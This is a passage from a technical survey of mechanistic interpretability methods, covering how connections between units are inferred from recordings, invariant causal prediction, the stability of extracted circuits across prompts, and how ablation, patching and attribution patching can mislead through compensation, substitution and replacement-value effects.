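| Liu and colleagues | neurons that share a signal | masked whole networks | mask the earlier neurons in a network and record the later ones |
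| Zheng and colleagues | correlation within a layer | removed hubs | none within a single pass |
| Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues | synergy or redundancy of a pair | disturbed or trained groups of heads | ablate two heads separately and together |

Ablation tests should also compare the pairs of units that the map connects with pairs it leaves unconnected, matched for layer and for how active the two units are. This control is needed because ablating almost any unit changes the residual stream, and that change can affect many later units, including ones that the map does not connect to the ablated unit. If the effects are no larger in the connected pairs than in the matched ones, the map has identified active units but not the connections between them.

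## Whether inferred connections persist when conditions vary

Two units can be active together in one kind of text for reasons that don't hold in another. If one unit responds to place names and another to capital letters, they are often active together in ordinary prose, but in text typed entirely in capitals, the second is active throughout and the first only at place names. Recording the network in several conditions can therefore expose false connections that more data of the same kind would only reinforce. The choice of recordings also mattered in the simulated neuron cultures, where periods of bursting gave much worse maps than quiet ones.

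However, some false connections hold in every condition, and a real influence can come and go while all the weights stay fixed.

### Invariant causal prediction

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turn persistence into a formal test. Suppose we want to find which of several recorded units are direct causes of unit c. If a set S contains all of c's direct causes, the relation between c and S should be the same in every condition, provided that no condition alters c itself. In the linear case, this means that in each condition e

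$$c^e = \mu + \sum_{j \in S} \gamma_j\, x_j^e + \varepsilon^e$$

where the activations $x_j$ can have any distribution, but μ, the coefficients γ and the distribution of the error ε must not change. The error must also be independent of the activations in S. The method has three steps:

1. For every possible set of candidates, including the empty set, predict c from that set and test whether the coefficients and errors are the same in all conditions.
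2. Discard the sets that fail.
3. Report only the units that belong to every remaining set.

The chain a→b→c from the earlier examples shows why the last step is needed. The table gives the variance of c that remains after the best linear prediction from each set. The variance of a rises from 1 to 4 in the second condition, and the variance of ε₁, which stands for everything else that feeds b, rises from 1 to 4 in the third.

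| Candidate causes of c | Ordinary text | a varies more | b's other inputs vary more |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.00 | 2.23 | 1.69 |
| a | 0.59 | 0.59 | 1.28 |
| b | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |
| a and b | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

With only the first two conditions, every set except the empty one passes. No unit belongs to all three of these sets, so the method reports nothing. The third condition eliminates the set that contains only a, which leaves b in every remaining set, and the method correctly reports b. A new condition therefore helps here only if it disturbs something between the false cause, a, and the target, so collecting more kinds of prompt that affect a alone will never rule a out.

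Peters and colleagues prove that if each test wrongly rejects a valid set with probability at most α, then all reported units are true causes with probability at least 1 − α. The method reports only units that belong to every set the tests keep, so it can report a false cause only if a test has rejected the true set. The guarantee doesn't require the faithfulness assumption or knowledge of what changed between conditions. However, the method often reports nothing. With a single condition, for example, the empty set always passes, so no unit can belong to every passing set.

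One example comes from experiments in which biologists disabled genes one at a time. The activity of the gene YMR321C varied more in the altered samples than in ordinary ones, so the empty set of predictors failed the test. Given the activity of another gene, YPL273W, the two groups did not differ significantly, so the set containing only YPL273W passed. The method will therefore report YPL273W unless some set without it also passes.

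A researcher can also create conditions by splitting existing data, as long as the variable used for the split isn't downstream of the target. Layer order makes this easy to check in a trained network. For example, a researcher can safely split the data by prompt format or by an activation in an earlier layer. Splitting by whether the model answered correctly is unsafe because the target may help determine the answer. If it does, the errors would differ between the two groups, and even the true causes would fail the test.

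The number of sets doubles with each added candidate. Twenty candidates give about a million sets, and 4,096 give far too many to test, so the method is practical only for a shortlist. Anything left off the shortlist becomes part of ε. If an omitted cause is more active in one condition than in another, the distribution of ε changes and the remaining true causes fail the test.

The published reply *Discussion of Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen* (2016) notes that causal discovery is difficult to validate with only the data at hand. Researchers who study a trained network can also test a result by patching the few units that the method reports.

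### Copies that persist and gates that don't

A trained network's weights are fixed, so c is the same function of its inputs in every condition. Even so, this method can't distinguish a true cause of c from anything that always matches it, because both have an equally stable relation to c.

Suppose b writes its activation to the residual stream, and a unit b′ copies it exactly into another direction that c doesn't read. In every condition, c has the same relation to b′ as to b. As with the copies discussed earlier, only an intervention can distinguish b from b′. The set containing b and the set containing b′ both pass the test, but they have no unit in common, so invariant causal prediction reports neither. A researcher who kept every correlation that recurred across conditions would report both.

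The method can still give a false result if the researcher recorded b′ but not b. The only candidates left in the chain are then a and b′, and every set that passes includes b′. The guarantee applies to any set with an invariant relation to the target, whether or not its members are causes.

An inexact copy is easier to detect. Let b″ equal b plus independent noise with variance 0.25. In ordinary text, the slope of c on b″ is 0.64. When a varies more, so does b, which makes the noise matter less and raises the slope to 0.74, so with enough data the test will reject b″. But the calculation is the same if b″ is an SAE's imperfect measurement of b, and in that case the test will reject a real connection.

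Real connections can also look unstable when one unit gates another. Let

$$c = a \cdot b$$

where b is either 0 or 1. The slope of c on a is 1 when b = 1 and 0 when b = 0, although the wiring is the same in both cases. If b varies independently of a within each condition, the slope equals the share of prompts on which b is 1. It could be 0.8 in one condition and 0.2 in another. Pooling equal numbers of prompts from both would give a slope of 0.5, which is wrong for each.

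Adding b to a linear regression doesn't solve the problem, because the slope on a still changes with the share of open gates. The relation becomes invariant only if the regression includes the product a·b or is flexible enough to learn it. Peters and colleagues allow for this by also stating their assumption with an arbitrary fixed function in place of the weighted sum. One of their two tests fits a single model to all the data and compares its errors between conditions. They note that this test extends easily to nonlinear models.

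Attention heads act as gates of this kind, so a linear map of connections will change whenever their attention shares change. A map that omits the connection from a to c when the gate b is 0 is correct for that condition, but the omission does not mean that the network's wiring differs between conditions or that the connection is noise. Recording the gate along with the other units can show why the connection disappeared.

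### Twelve features that influence each other through text

J-PCMCI+ extends the PC algorithm to time series recorded under several conditions. It pools the data from these conditions and can include what the researcher changed in each as an extra variable in the graph. *Emergence of Psychopathological Computations in Large Language Models* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) applied it to twelve models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families to test a theory from psychiatry that mental disorders persist because symptoms keep each other going.

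One study examined twelve features of each model's activations. Six were associated with depression, such as guilt and low self-esteem, and six with mania, such as grandiosity and risk-seeking. The researchers found these features by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE) that also had to classify sentences by symptom.

To get a time series, Lee and colleagues had each model answer the same 30 questions at each of 50 steps. Along with each question, the model received only the other 29 questions and its answers to them from the previous step. During steps 1–25, they steered the model by adding the direction of one feature to its activations while it answered the four questions most closely related to that feature. The model then continued for another 25 steps without steering. They did this for each of the twelve features and repeated the experiment ten times.

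In Qwen3-32B, the model used for the main results, steering one feature also increased the activation of others in the same group, and many stayed active after the steering stopped. The inferred graph had dense loops of positive links among the depression features and among the mania features. Links between the two groups were much sparser and generally weak or negative. Larger models tended to have denser graphs.

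These links run through the text the model writes, not within a single pass through the model. Guilt at step 10 can influence depressed mood at step 11 only because the model writes an answer that expresses guilt and then reads it. This is also why the graph can contain loops, which a single pass cannot. The text carries much more than the twelve features from one step to the next, so a generally gloomy tone could raise both guilt and depressed mood at the next step without either influencing the other. J-PCMCI+ assumes that there is no such hidden common cause, which Lee and colleagues describe as a strong assumption that is often difficult to justify.

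The steering is better evidence of influence than the graph, because changing one feature was followed by changes in others, but it doesn't show which influences were direct.

To check how stable the links were, Lee and colleagues also inferred the graph 1,000 times from the data for steps 1–25, each time choosing one of the ten repetitions at random for each steered feature, and kept the links that appeared in at least 70% of the graphs. This tests stability across repetitions of the same experiment, but it can't test whether a link persists from one condition to another, because J-PCMCI+ assumes here that the links are the same at every step and whichever feature is steered. A harder test would be to infer a graph from the last 25 steps alone. If links among the features keep them active without steering, that graph should contain the same links.

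### How much circuits change with the prompts

Circuit-finding methods that rely on interventions also have a stability problem, because they estimate each component's effect from a sample of prompts. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, find that a component's exact effect varies greatly from one input to the next. Gradient approximations such as EAP add further error, and averaging the noisy scores over a dataset gives circuits that can change greatly after small changes to the data or settings.

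Agreement between circuits can be low when many edges have effects close to the method's threshold. If a method keeps edges whose average effect in a sample exceeds 0.1, and an edge's true average effect is exactly 0.1, the method will keep that edge in about half of all samples, however large they are. Given two independent samples, it will keep the edge in both with probability of about 1/4, and in at least one with probability of about 3/4. Two circuits made up entirely of such edges would therefore share only about a third of all the edges found in either.

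Before concluding that two kinds of prompt use different circuits, one has to know how much circuits differ when the kind of prompt stays the same. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison in five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The models had to copy a word. Each prompt contained five words, a target word, ten distracting words, and then the first five words again. The correct continuation was the target word. The words had no meaningful order, so the researchers could vary how common they were in the training text without changing the task.

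They used four bands of word frequency, matched for word length, and a control condition with words from all four. For each model and condition, they drew three separate sets of prompts and used ACDC to extract a circuit from each, which gave 75 circuits. They measured the overlap of two circuits as the number of shared edges divided by the number of edges in at least one of them. The table gives the average overlap, then the average accuracy when only the circuit's edges carry information from the original prompt.

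| Model | Overlap, same band | Overlap, different bands | Accuracy on own condition | Accuracy on other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70m | 0.795 | 0.763 | 42% | 39% |
| Pythia-160m | 0.589 | 0.557 | 92% | 90% |
| Pythia-410m | 0.446 | 0.430 | 96% | 95% |
| Pythia-1b | 0.478 | 0.465 | 93% | 90% |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.385 | 0.366 | 88% | 86% |

In the largest model, circuits from different frequency bands overlap by 0.366 and circuits from the same band by 0.385, so the first figure is little evidence that common and rare words use different circuits. If the circuits are equal in size, a pair from different bands shares about 54% of its edges, and a pair from the same band about 56%. The difference is statistically reliable in all five models, but it is tiny compared with the variation between repeated extractions.

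The circuits were also nearly interchangeable. A circuit extracted from one set of prompts performed as well on another set from the same band as on its own, even though in the largest model only 21% to 27% of edges appeared in all three extractions. Circuits lost an average of 1 to 3 percentage points when tested on other conditions.

These averages obscure a larger difference in the largest model, where circuits from the two rarer bands had an accuracy of 92.1% on common words, but circuits from the two more common bands had only 71.7% on rare words. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to circuit size, because the rare-word circuits were larger and contained most of the edges in the others. The circuits from common words may therefore be incomplete versions of the same mechanism. A researcher who extracted a circuit from common words alone would have missed edges needed for rare words.

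### Why different edges can give the same answer

Redundant routes can explain how circuits with such different edges perform equally well. Suppose an output is max(a, b), where a and b are both 1. ACDC tests edges one at a time. If it tests a first, the output stays at 1 without it, so ACDC deletes that edge. Removing b would then lower the output to 0, so it keeps b. If it tests b first, it keeps a instead. Both circuits reproduce the output but share no edges. When two routes are almost equally good, a small change in the prompts can also change which one ACDC keeps.

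Bayat Makou and colleagues compared two rules for combining circuits from five conditions. Keeping only the edges found in all five preserved 71% of the circuit's accuracy in the smallest model but 14% in the largest. Keeping the edges found in at least three recovered at least 99% of the lost accuracy in every model except the smallest, where they considered the estimate too unreliable.

Two interchangeable routes would produce the same pattern. If extraction picks one of them at random in each of the five conditions, it picks the same one every time with probability 1/16, so the strict rule usually deletes both. The majority rule always keeps one, because one route must appear in at least three conditions. With more routes, a majority rule can fail too. If there are three equally likely routes and three extractions, the extractions all pick different routes 22% of the time, and a rule that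 requires two appearances then deletes all three. Stability across conditions is therefore a poor test of whether an edge matters when the network has several ways to do the same thing.

Bayat Makou and colleagues also report that edges specific to one band help almost as much on other bands. When they added these edges to the core shared by all conditions, the gain on other bands was 81% to 97% of the gain on the edges' own band. But the added edges probably include many that several bands share, which weakens this evidence because shared edges would help on all of those bands. The gains on the edges' own band are as large as the entire gap between the core and the full circuit, yet the paper elsewhere finds that edges unique to one condition add almost nothing. The accuracies of whole circuits don't have this problem.

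Another experiment replaced the residual stream at the last token with its value from a prompt in a different band. In the four larger models, the output followed the second prompt at least 94% of the time, almost exactly as often as when both prompts came from the same band. But this result comes from the layer where the replacement worked best (layer 23 of 24 in Pythia-410m and layer 21 of 24 in the largest model), and by then the model may have already found the word to copy. The experiment shows that late layers represent the answer in a form that is interchangeable between bands, but earlier layers could still have computed it differently in each band.

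### Whether the test could have found a difference

A method that never detects different mechanisms would have given the same results, so Bayat Makou and colleagues built a task that requires two. The first token of each prompt determined whether a small transformer had to copy a token from the prompt or recall one from a table it had memorised during training. Seven of the ten models learned both rules. In six of those, ablation confirmed that copying depended on attention heads in the later layers and recall on neuron blocks.

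They then extracted circuits from these six models the same way. Circuits for the same rule overlapped by 0.79 on average, and circuits for different rules by 0.21, not far above the 0.14 expected from their sizes alone. Edges specific to one rule did not help on the other. The procedure can therefore detect a difference in mechanism this large. A pretrained model might contain mechanisms that differ more subtly, such as two that use the same edges at different token positions, and these circuits would not distinguish them.

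The small advantage of circuits on their own band is harder to interpret. In the test that added edges to the shared core, the advantage was about 2 to 3 percentage points and statistically significant in all five models. It disappeared when the researchers set activations outside the circuit to zero instead of replacing them with values from another prompt, so they conclude that it probably came from the ablation method. However, setting activations to zero also reduced the accuracy of the three largest models to near chance, so their circuits could hardly be compared.

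How strictly one tests a circuit matters even more. Many studies keep every outgoing edge of any component in the circuit, even edges the circuit leaves out. Doing this raised the accuracy of the shared core by 22 percentage points in the smallest model and 85 in the largest. A circuit missing most of the necessary edges could therefore look nearly complete, and comparing conditions under this test could not show which edges each condition needs.

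Results were similar on a second task, in which the models had to choose between "is" and "are" when a noun of the opposite number stood between the subject and the verb. Circuits from different frequency bands overlapped about as much as circuits from the same band. Only one of the five models showed a significant advantage for circuits tested on their own band, and that advantage was 1.9 percentage points. Rare-word circuits did not tend to be larger or transfer better on this task, so that pattern may be specific to copying.

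Word frequency did have one consistent effect within the models. Predictions settled later for rare words (78% to 90% of the way through the layers) than for common ones (61% to 72%). Bayat Makou and colleagues don't know why. Comparing the circuits' edges would not have revealed this difference, since predictions settled at almost the same point in each circuit as in the full model.

### Baselines for stability

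A stability score depends on what the researcher varied. Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues, in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, inferred graphs from image classifiers by weakening each node's outgoing weights and testing whether the score of a class changed. They repeated this 1,000 times with different degrees of weakening, from almost complete removal to about half strength. Of all the nodes that appeared in any graph, 98% to 100% appeared in every one. This shows that the degree of weakening hardly affects which nodes appear. But they did not vary the kind of image, so the same nodes might not matter for other images of the class.

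An untrained copy of the network, with the same architecture but random weights, would provide another useful baseline. It would also produce correlations that recur from one sample to the next, because both networks read the same text and in both the residual stream carries the output of early layers forward. If a method finds as many stable connections in the untrained copy as in the trained network, their stability is not evidence that the network learned them. The connections in the untrained copy could still be causal, since random weights also transmit influence, so this baseline tests whether training produced the connections, not whether they are causal.

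Finding one circuit repeatedly also doesn't show that it is the only one. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite another study by Méloux's group, which listed every valid explanation of small networks trained on logical functions. Many networks had several circuits that made no errors, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. The number of valid explanations grew rapidly with network size.

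One alternative to comparing edges is to test whether two networks carry out the same procedure. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, make many variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit. They then check whether the internal representations of one network's variants are closer to each other than to those of the second network. A score near 1 means this comparison does not distinguish the networks.

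One test of the score used 600 small transformers that checked whether ten numbers were a permutation of 1 to 10. Each followed one of six known procedures, four based on sorting and two on counting. Scores were high between transformers that followed the same procedure, averaged 0.43 within the sorting group, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the IOI task, the average was at least 0.73 within each of two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia, but only 0.13 between them, in line with earlier reports that the families use different circuits. For pretrained models, however, the researcher must already know which components lie outside the circuit to alter them and create variants of the model. If ACDC returns a different circuit from each sample of prompts, these variants will depend on which circuit the researcher happened to find.

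## Where direct interventions mislead

Ablation and patching have so far been the standard for judging connections inferred from recordings. An intervention shows what happens when a researcher sets a unit to a particular value on a particular input. The result misleads when the researcher treats it as a general measure of how much the unit matters. For example, if disabling a transistor stops only the game Donkey Kong, a researcher could wrongly conclude that the transistor is specialized for that game.

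### Units that can replace each other

If an output is max(a, b) and units a and b are both 1, removing either unit changes nothing, but removing both lowers the output to 0. Ablating them one at a time therefore makes both look irrelevant. If the output is min(a, b) instead, removing either unit lowers it from 1 to 0, so the two separate effects add up to 2, even though removing both units lowers the output by only 1.

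Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's earnings among its members. To apply them to a network, start with every unit removed and restore the units one at a time. A unit's Shapley value is the change it makes when restored, averaged over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}} \big[v(B \cup \{i\}) - v(B)\big]$$

Here n is the number of units, B is the set of units restored before i, and v is the network's performance with only the listed units active. Under max(a, b), the first unit restored adds 1 and the second adds nothing, while under min(a, b), the first adds nothing and the second adds 1. Each unit therefore has a value of ½ in both cases. These values add up to the whole output, but they don't distinguish substitutes from units that are both necessary. Distinguishing them requires comparing single ablations with joint ones.

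Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single ablations with Shapley values in a small network evolved to play Space Invaders. The network had 12 inputs describing the screen and six outputs, one for each action, and it averaged 337 points, while random play averaged 148. They removed every neuron and every connection one at a time, then estimated Shapley values from 1,000 random orders.

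Removing neuron 0 alone had almost no effect, but it had the highest Shapley value of any neuron. Removing only its connection to itself did more damage than removing any other single connection, even though removing the neuron also removes that connection. This is because neuron 0 is the output for "no action", and its connection to itself keeps its activity low. Without that connection, an input from neuron −4 raises neuron 0's activity above that of the other outputs, and the agent mostly does nothing. Removing the input from neuron −4 as well restores the agent's play.

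A simplified version reproduces the signs of the Shapley values. Performance is 0 when the input is present without the self-connection, and 1 otherwise. The self-connection then has a Shapley value of +½ and the input has −½. Removing the input from the intact network does not change performance. The input's negative value comes entirely from networks without the self-connection.

Fakhar and Hilgetag conclude that single ablations gave biased results and that Shapley values were more accurate. But they had no independent measure of each unit's importance, and a Shapley value describes an average over many damaged networks, which may not be what a researcher wants to know about the intact network. Their evidence that single ablations miss interactions is stronger, because they traced this failure to its mechanism.

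They also measured how much each single ablation changed the correlations among neurons. Ablations that changed the correlations more also tended to lower the score more, which seemed to confirm the single-ablation ranking. But the changes in correlation had no such relation to the Shapley values. Two measures can therefore agree even when both fail to capture the same interaction.

### Later layers that compensate

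Something similar happens in language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) ablated one attention layer at a time in a model with 7 billion parameters, replacing the layer's output with its output on other prompts. They used 1,209 prompts about facts such as which sport an athlete plays, and measured how much each later layer directly added to the score of the model's original answer. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the model, changes in later layers restored about 70% of the lost score.

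Part of the compensation came from a later attention layer contributing more than before, which McGrath and colleagues call the Hydra effect. The rest came from neuron blocks that normally lower the leading answer's score but now lowered it less. The model developed these backups even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that disables units at random during training. Other researchers had suggested that models learn such backups from dropout.

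Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found compensation for single attention heads on ordinary text in several model families. It was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Perhaps 30% of it came from normalisation, the step that divides the residual stream by its overall size before the model computes its output. Removing a head usually shrinks the stream, so the division scales up everything that remains. Suppose the correct answer has a logit of 15, of which a head contributes 0.5, and removing the head scales up the rest by 2%. The logit changes by

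$$0.02 \times 15 - 1.02 \times 0.5 = -0.21$$

so the head looks less than half as important as its direct contribution, although no other unit has taken over its work.

More recent experiments confirm that compensation can hide important heads. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied the IOI task in GPT-2 small, where three heads play a large part in writing the correct name to the output. The correct name normally leads its rival by 2.57 logits. Removing all three lowered this lead by only 0.28, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues held the backup heads at their original outputs, the lead fell by a further 0.57.

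One method for finding backups ablates each remaining head with the three main heads present and again with them removed, then ranks the heads by how much larger the effect is the second time. It ranked a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary single ablation. On other sets of heads and another task, the ranking agreed with measured compensation in 11 of 12 cases, but the average rank correlation was 0.12. The method's success on the IOI circuit may therefore be weak evidence that it finds backups well elsewhere.

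Testing a single direct connection can also miss compensation. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) compares removing a group of retrieval heads from Pythia-410M with removing only their direct input to selected backup heads. The backup heads contributed more after the full removal, but not when only the direct input was removed. Their response must therefore depend on other routes, which a map of direct connections between the two groups would omit.

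### Backups and counterweights

When one unit is removed, another can compensate either by switching on or by no longer cancelling part of the first unit's effect. Suppose the output is c + r, where c = 1 and r = −0.7c. Removing c lowers the output from 0.3 to 0, much less than c's direct contribution of 1, because r's negative contribution disappears too. Now suppose instead that r is 0 when c is present and 0.7 when c is removed. Removing c then lowers the output from 1 to 0.7, again by 0.3. Setting c to 0.5 distinguishes the two cases, because the output falls by 0.15 in the first and, if half of c is enough to keep r at 0, by 0.5 in the second.

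In the first case, c has an ordinary effective connection to r, and their activations are perfectly correlated whenever c varies. In the second, the connection cannot be inferred from recordings in which c is always present.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied four language models that judged statements true or false. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried about half the verdict. They varied those neurons through intermediate values and measured the contributions of 81 later units, most of which changed roughly linearly. As the main signal weakened, the contribution rose in 52 units and fell in 16. They call the 52 units counterweights and argue that apparent self-repair occurs because these units already oppose the main signal in the intact model and oppose it less as it weakens.

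Lines fitted at three values also predicted the response at two others reasonably well. However, Ahmad and colleagues selected units that write words related to truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not be typical. The main experiments also cover only one task.

Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found opposition of this kind in runs without ablation. In five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, and the vectors that adjacent layers write have an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. But the pattern is absent in GPT-2, so it can't explain the backup heads there. Ahmad and colleagues tested heads in GPT-2's IOI circuit, and seven of the ten that the intervention could reach behaved as counterweights. Some heads that look like dormant backups may therefore be visible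 in recordings, if the main heads vary enough in those recordings.

### The choice of replacement value

Researchers use replacement values other than zero and the average. Resample ablation uses the unit's value on a randomly chosen input, and optimal ablation uses whichever constant does the least damage to the model's predictions. The table gives the value of a later unit c in three small examples.

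| Normal activations | Function | Normal c | Zero | Average | Resampled | Optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a is 4 or 6 | c = max(0, 3 − a) | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a is −1 or 1 | c = a² | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a and b are both −1 or both 1 | c = (a − b)² | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 or 4 | 1 |

In the first example, a never affects c in normal operation, but zero ablation makes it look as if a had been suppressing c. In the second, the average is a value that a never takes. In the third, every replacement can create a combination that the network never produces, even though resampling uses only values of a that occur. The connection from a to c is real in the sense that changing a alone changes c, but it has no effect for any normal input.

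*Optimal ablation for interpretability*, by Li and Janson, distinguishes the damage caused by losing information from "spoofing", the damage caused by a misleading replacement value. Li and Janson compared replacement values for every attention head and neuron block in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, optimal ablation had 11.1% of the effect of zero ablation, 17.7% of that of resample ablation and 33.0% of that of mean ablation. None of the four replacements carries any information about the current input, so Li and Janson attribute the extra damage from the other three to spoofing.

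The replacement value also affected which components looked most important. Li and Janson made a reference ranking by patching in values from prompts with different names. This ranking had a correlation of 0.907 with the one from optimal ablation but only 0.590 with the one from zero ablation. Optimal ablation still doesn't reveal when one component can substitute for another. For example, if a network computes max(a, b), where b is always 1 and a never exceeds 1, replacing a with any constant up to 1 does no damage.

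The same replacement can also remove different amounts of signal on different prompts. Ahmad and colleagues measure this on a scale where +1 is the unit's normal value, −1 is its value on the paired prompt with the opposite answer, and 0 is halfway between. If v is the replacement, m the midpoint and Δ the paired value minus the normal one, its position is

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

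Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 for a true statement and 1 for its false counterpart. We write λ for the neuron's position on a scale where the true statement in each pair is at +1 and the false one is at −1. Zero ablation on the true statement gives λ = −2, which is past the value for the false one. For another pair, with activations of 2.1 and 1.9, replacing the true statement's activation with a dataset average of 2.5 gives λ = +5. Mean ablation is supposed to remove the signal, but it makes this one five times as strong. Patching in the activation from the paired prompt avoids this problem because it always gives λ = −1.

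Neuroscientists have a similar concern. *Combining brain perturbation and neuroimaging in non-human primates* warns that stimulating or silencing part of a brain may put it in a state it would not reach on its own, and advises caution in drawing causal conclusions from disturbing a single node.

### False negatives of attribution patching

Attribution patching (AtP), the counterpart of EAP for units instead of edges, can miss effects that exact patching would find. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, identified two common causes of these misses in Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters.

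Estimating a patch's effect from the local slope can fail when attention is saturated. Suppose a head divides its attention between two tokens, and the first token's score exceeds the second's by 8. The first token then receives 99.97% of the attention, and the slope of its share with respect to the score difference is only 0.0003. If patching changes the difference from 8 to −2, the share falls by 88 percentage points, but the slope predicts a fall of only 0.3 points. Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the attention shares exactly and using the slope only for the rest of the model.

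The second cause is cancellation. Suppose a unit has an effect of +10 by one route and −9 by another, so patching it changes the output by 1. If the approximation overestimates the size of the second effect by 10%, the estimate becomes 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. To disrupt such cancellations, Kramár and colleagues run the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values of the estimates. They call the method with both corrections AtP\*.

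The AtP\* paper also estimates how large an effect the method could have missed. After setting aside the highest-ranked units, it patches random subsets of the rest and compares the results for subsets that include a given unit with those that don't. This gives an upper bound at a chosen confidence level, but it assumes that the effects of different units roughly add up. Units that can substitute for each other violate that assumption, because their effect may appear only when both are patched. If each subset contains 1% of the units, two particular substitutes appear together in only about one subset in 10,000, so the test will rarely detect them.

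Experiments by Gong and colleagues show why a better approximation doesn't solve this problem. On the backup heads in GPT-2 small, the probability of ranking a backup above another head was 0.650 for AtP and 0.665 for a version of AtP\* with the correction for cancellation. Both methods approximate the effect of patching a single unit in an intact network, which is small for a backup. Applying the same version of AtP\* with and without the main heads, and comparing the results, raised the probability to 0.938.

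### What each measurement costs

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. The table shows roughly how many model runs each measurement would take per prompt, or per pair of prompts if the method requires a pair. It leaves out a few shared reference runs.

| Measurement | Runs |
|---|---|
| Record all activations | 1 |
| Attribution patching | 2 forward, 1 backward |
| Ablate each head | 144 |
| Ablate each other head with three main heads present, then removed | 282 |
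| Ablate every pair of heads | 10,296 |
| Estimate Shapley values from 1,000 random orders | 144,000 |
| Ablate every possible set of heads | 2 × 10⁴³ |

Exact Shapley values take too much computation even for much coarser units, such as layers. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) calculates that the layers of a 32-layer model would require 32 × 2³² evaluations, or about 137 billion. Reusing results would reduce this to 4.3 billion, the number of distinct sets of layers. *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning* (2026) saves computation by sampling further only for neurons whose place among the most important is still uncertain.

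Ablating units one at a time also takes a lot of compute when the units are small. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and token position for a 1,024-token prompt in a model with 70 billion parameters. They recommend ranking the units with AtP and then patching them exactly, starting with the highest-ranked.

Recordings save little computation when the aim is to find units that affect one chosen output, because AtP takes only about three passes. They save much more when the aim is to map connections between units. A gradient calculation gives the influence of all earlier units on one target, so 4,096 targets normally require 4,096 backward passes per prompt. Recordings avoid these backward passes, but they have to include many prompts, and the resulting scores measure dependence instead of influence.

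### Using recordings to choose interventions

Recordings can help most with choosing which units to ablate together, since testing every combination is impossible. Units that substitute for each other often carry the same information, so their activations should tend to be correlated. In the experiments on GPT-2 small, a score based on which heads were active together ranked a backup head above another head 93% of the time, almost as often as the method that compares ablations.

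The top of that list was much less reliable. Gong and colleagues removed its first eight heads along with the three main ones and compared the IOI score with the score after removing the known backups. The scores differed by 1.79 logits, more than for random heads (1.24) or the heads their own method selected (0.99). Recordings therefore seem better suited to making a broad shortlist than a final choice. For example, keeping 30 of the 141 candidate heads would reduce the conditional test from 282 ablations to 60, provided the backups are among the 30.

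The shortlist could still miss a completely dormant backup. Gong and colleagues prove that such a unit can have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect as an irrelevant one. The backups in GPT-2 small were easier to find because they already contributed 0.57 to the score before anything was removed.

High activity alone is a poor reason to select a unit. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024) point out in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions* that a unit's activity may not reflect its contribution to behaviour, because later parts of the network transform its output. A very active unit contributes nothing if later weights cancel its output.

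Recordings can also supply better replacement values. Suppose units a and b agree on 99% of a million prompts. In the other 10,000, one unit is active without the other, and a researcher can patch both units with their values from one of these prompts. This avoids a combination like the one in the third ablation example, where a and b never differ in normal operation. If a and b agree on every recorded prompt, a researcher can still change one alone, but the result may be behaviour that never occurs on ordinary inputs.

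### Checking one intervention with another

Further interventions can expose most of these errors. A researcher who suspects spoofing can try another replacement value, and one who suspects compensation can hold the later units at their original activations. By contrast, some ambiguities in recordings remain no matter how much data of the same kind one collects.

Suppose units a, b and d are either all 0 or all 1 on each recorded input. The six functions in the table all fit the recordings. Three interventions on an input where the units are all 1 are enough to tell the functions apart.

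| Output | a set to 0 | b set to 0 | a and b set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| b | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| (a + b)/2 | ½ | ½ | 0 |
| max(a, b) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| min(a, b) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| d | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Ablating a and b separately can't distinguish max(a, b) from d, but ablating them together can. The researcher still has to think of running the joint ablation and include every substitute in it. If the output were max(a, b, d), removing a and b would leave it at 1, just as if it depended only on d. Removing only d would also leave it at 1, so only removing all three would show that any of them matters.

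If ten units are known to be copies of one another, ablating every possible set of them takes 1,023 ablations, which is feasible. Ablating every possible set of 144 heads is not feasible, so some indication of which heads are copies is needed first. Recordings of activations show which units are copies, although they can't show which copies the output uses.
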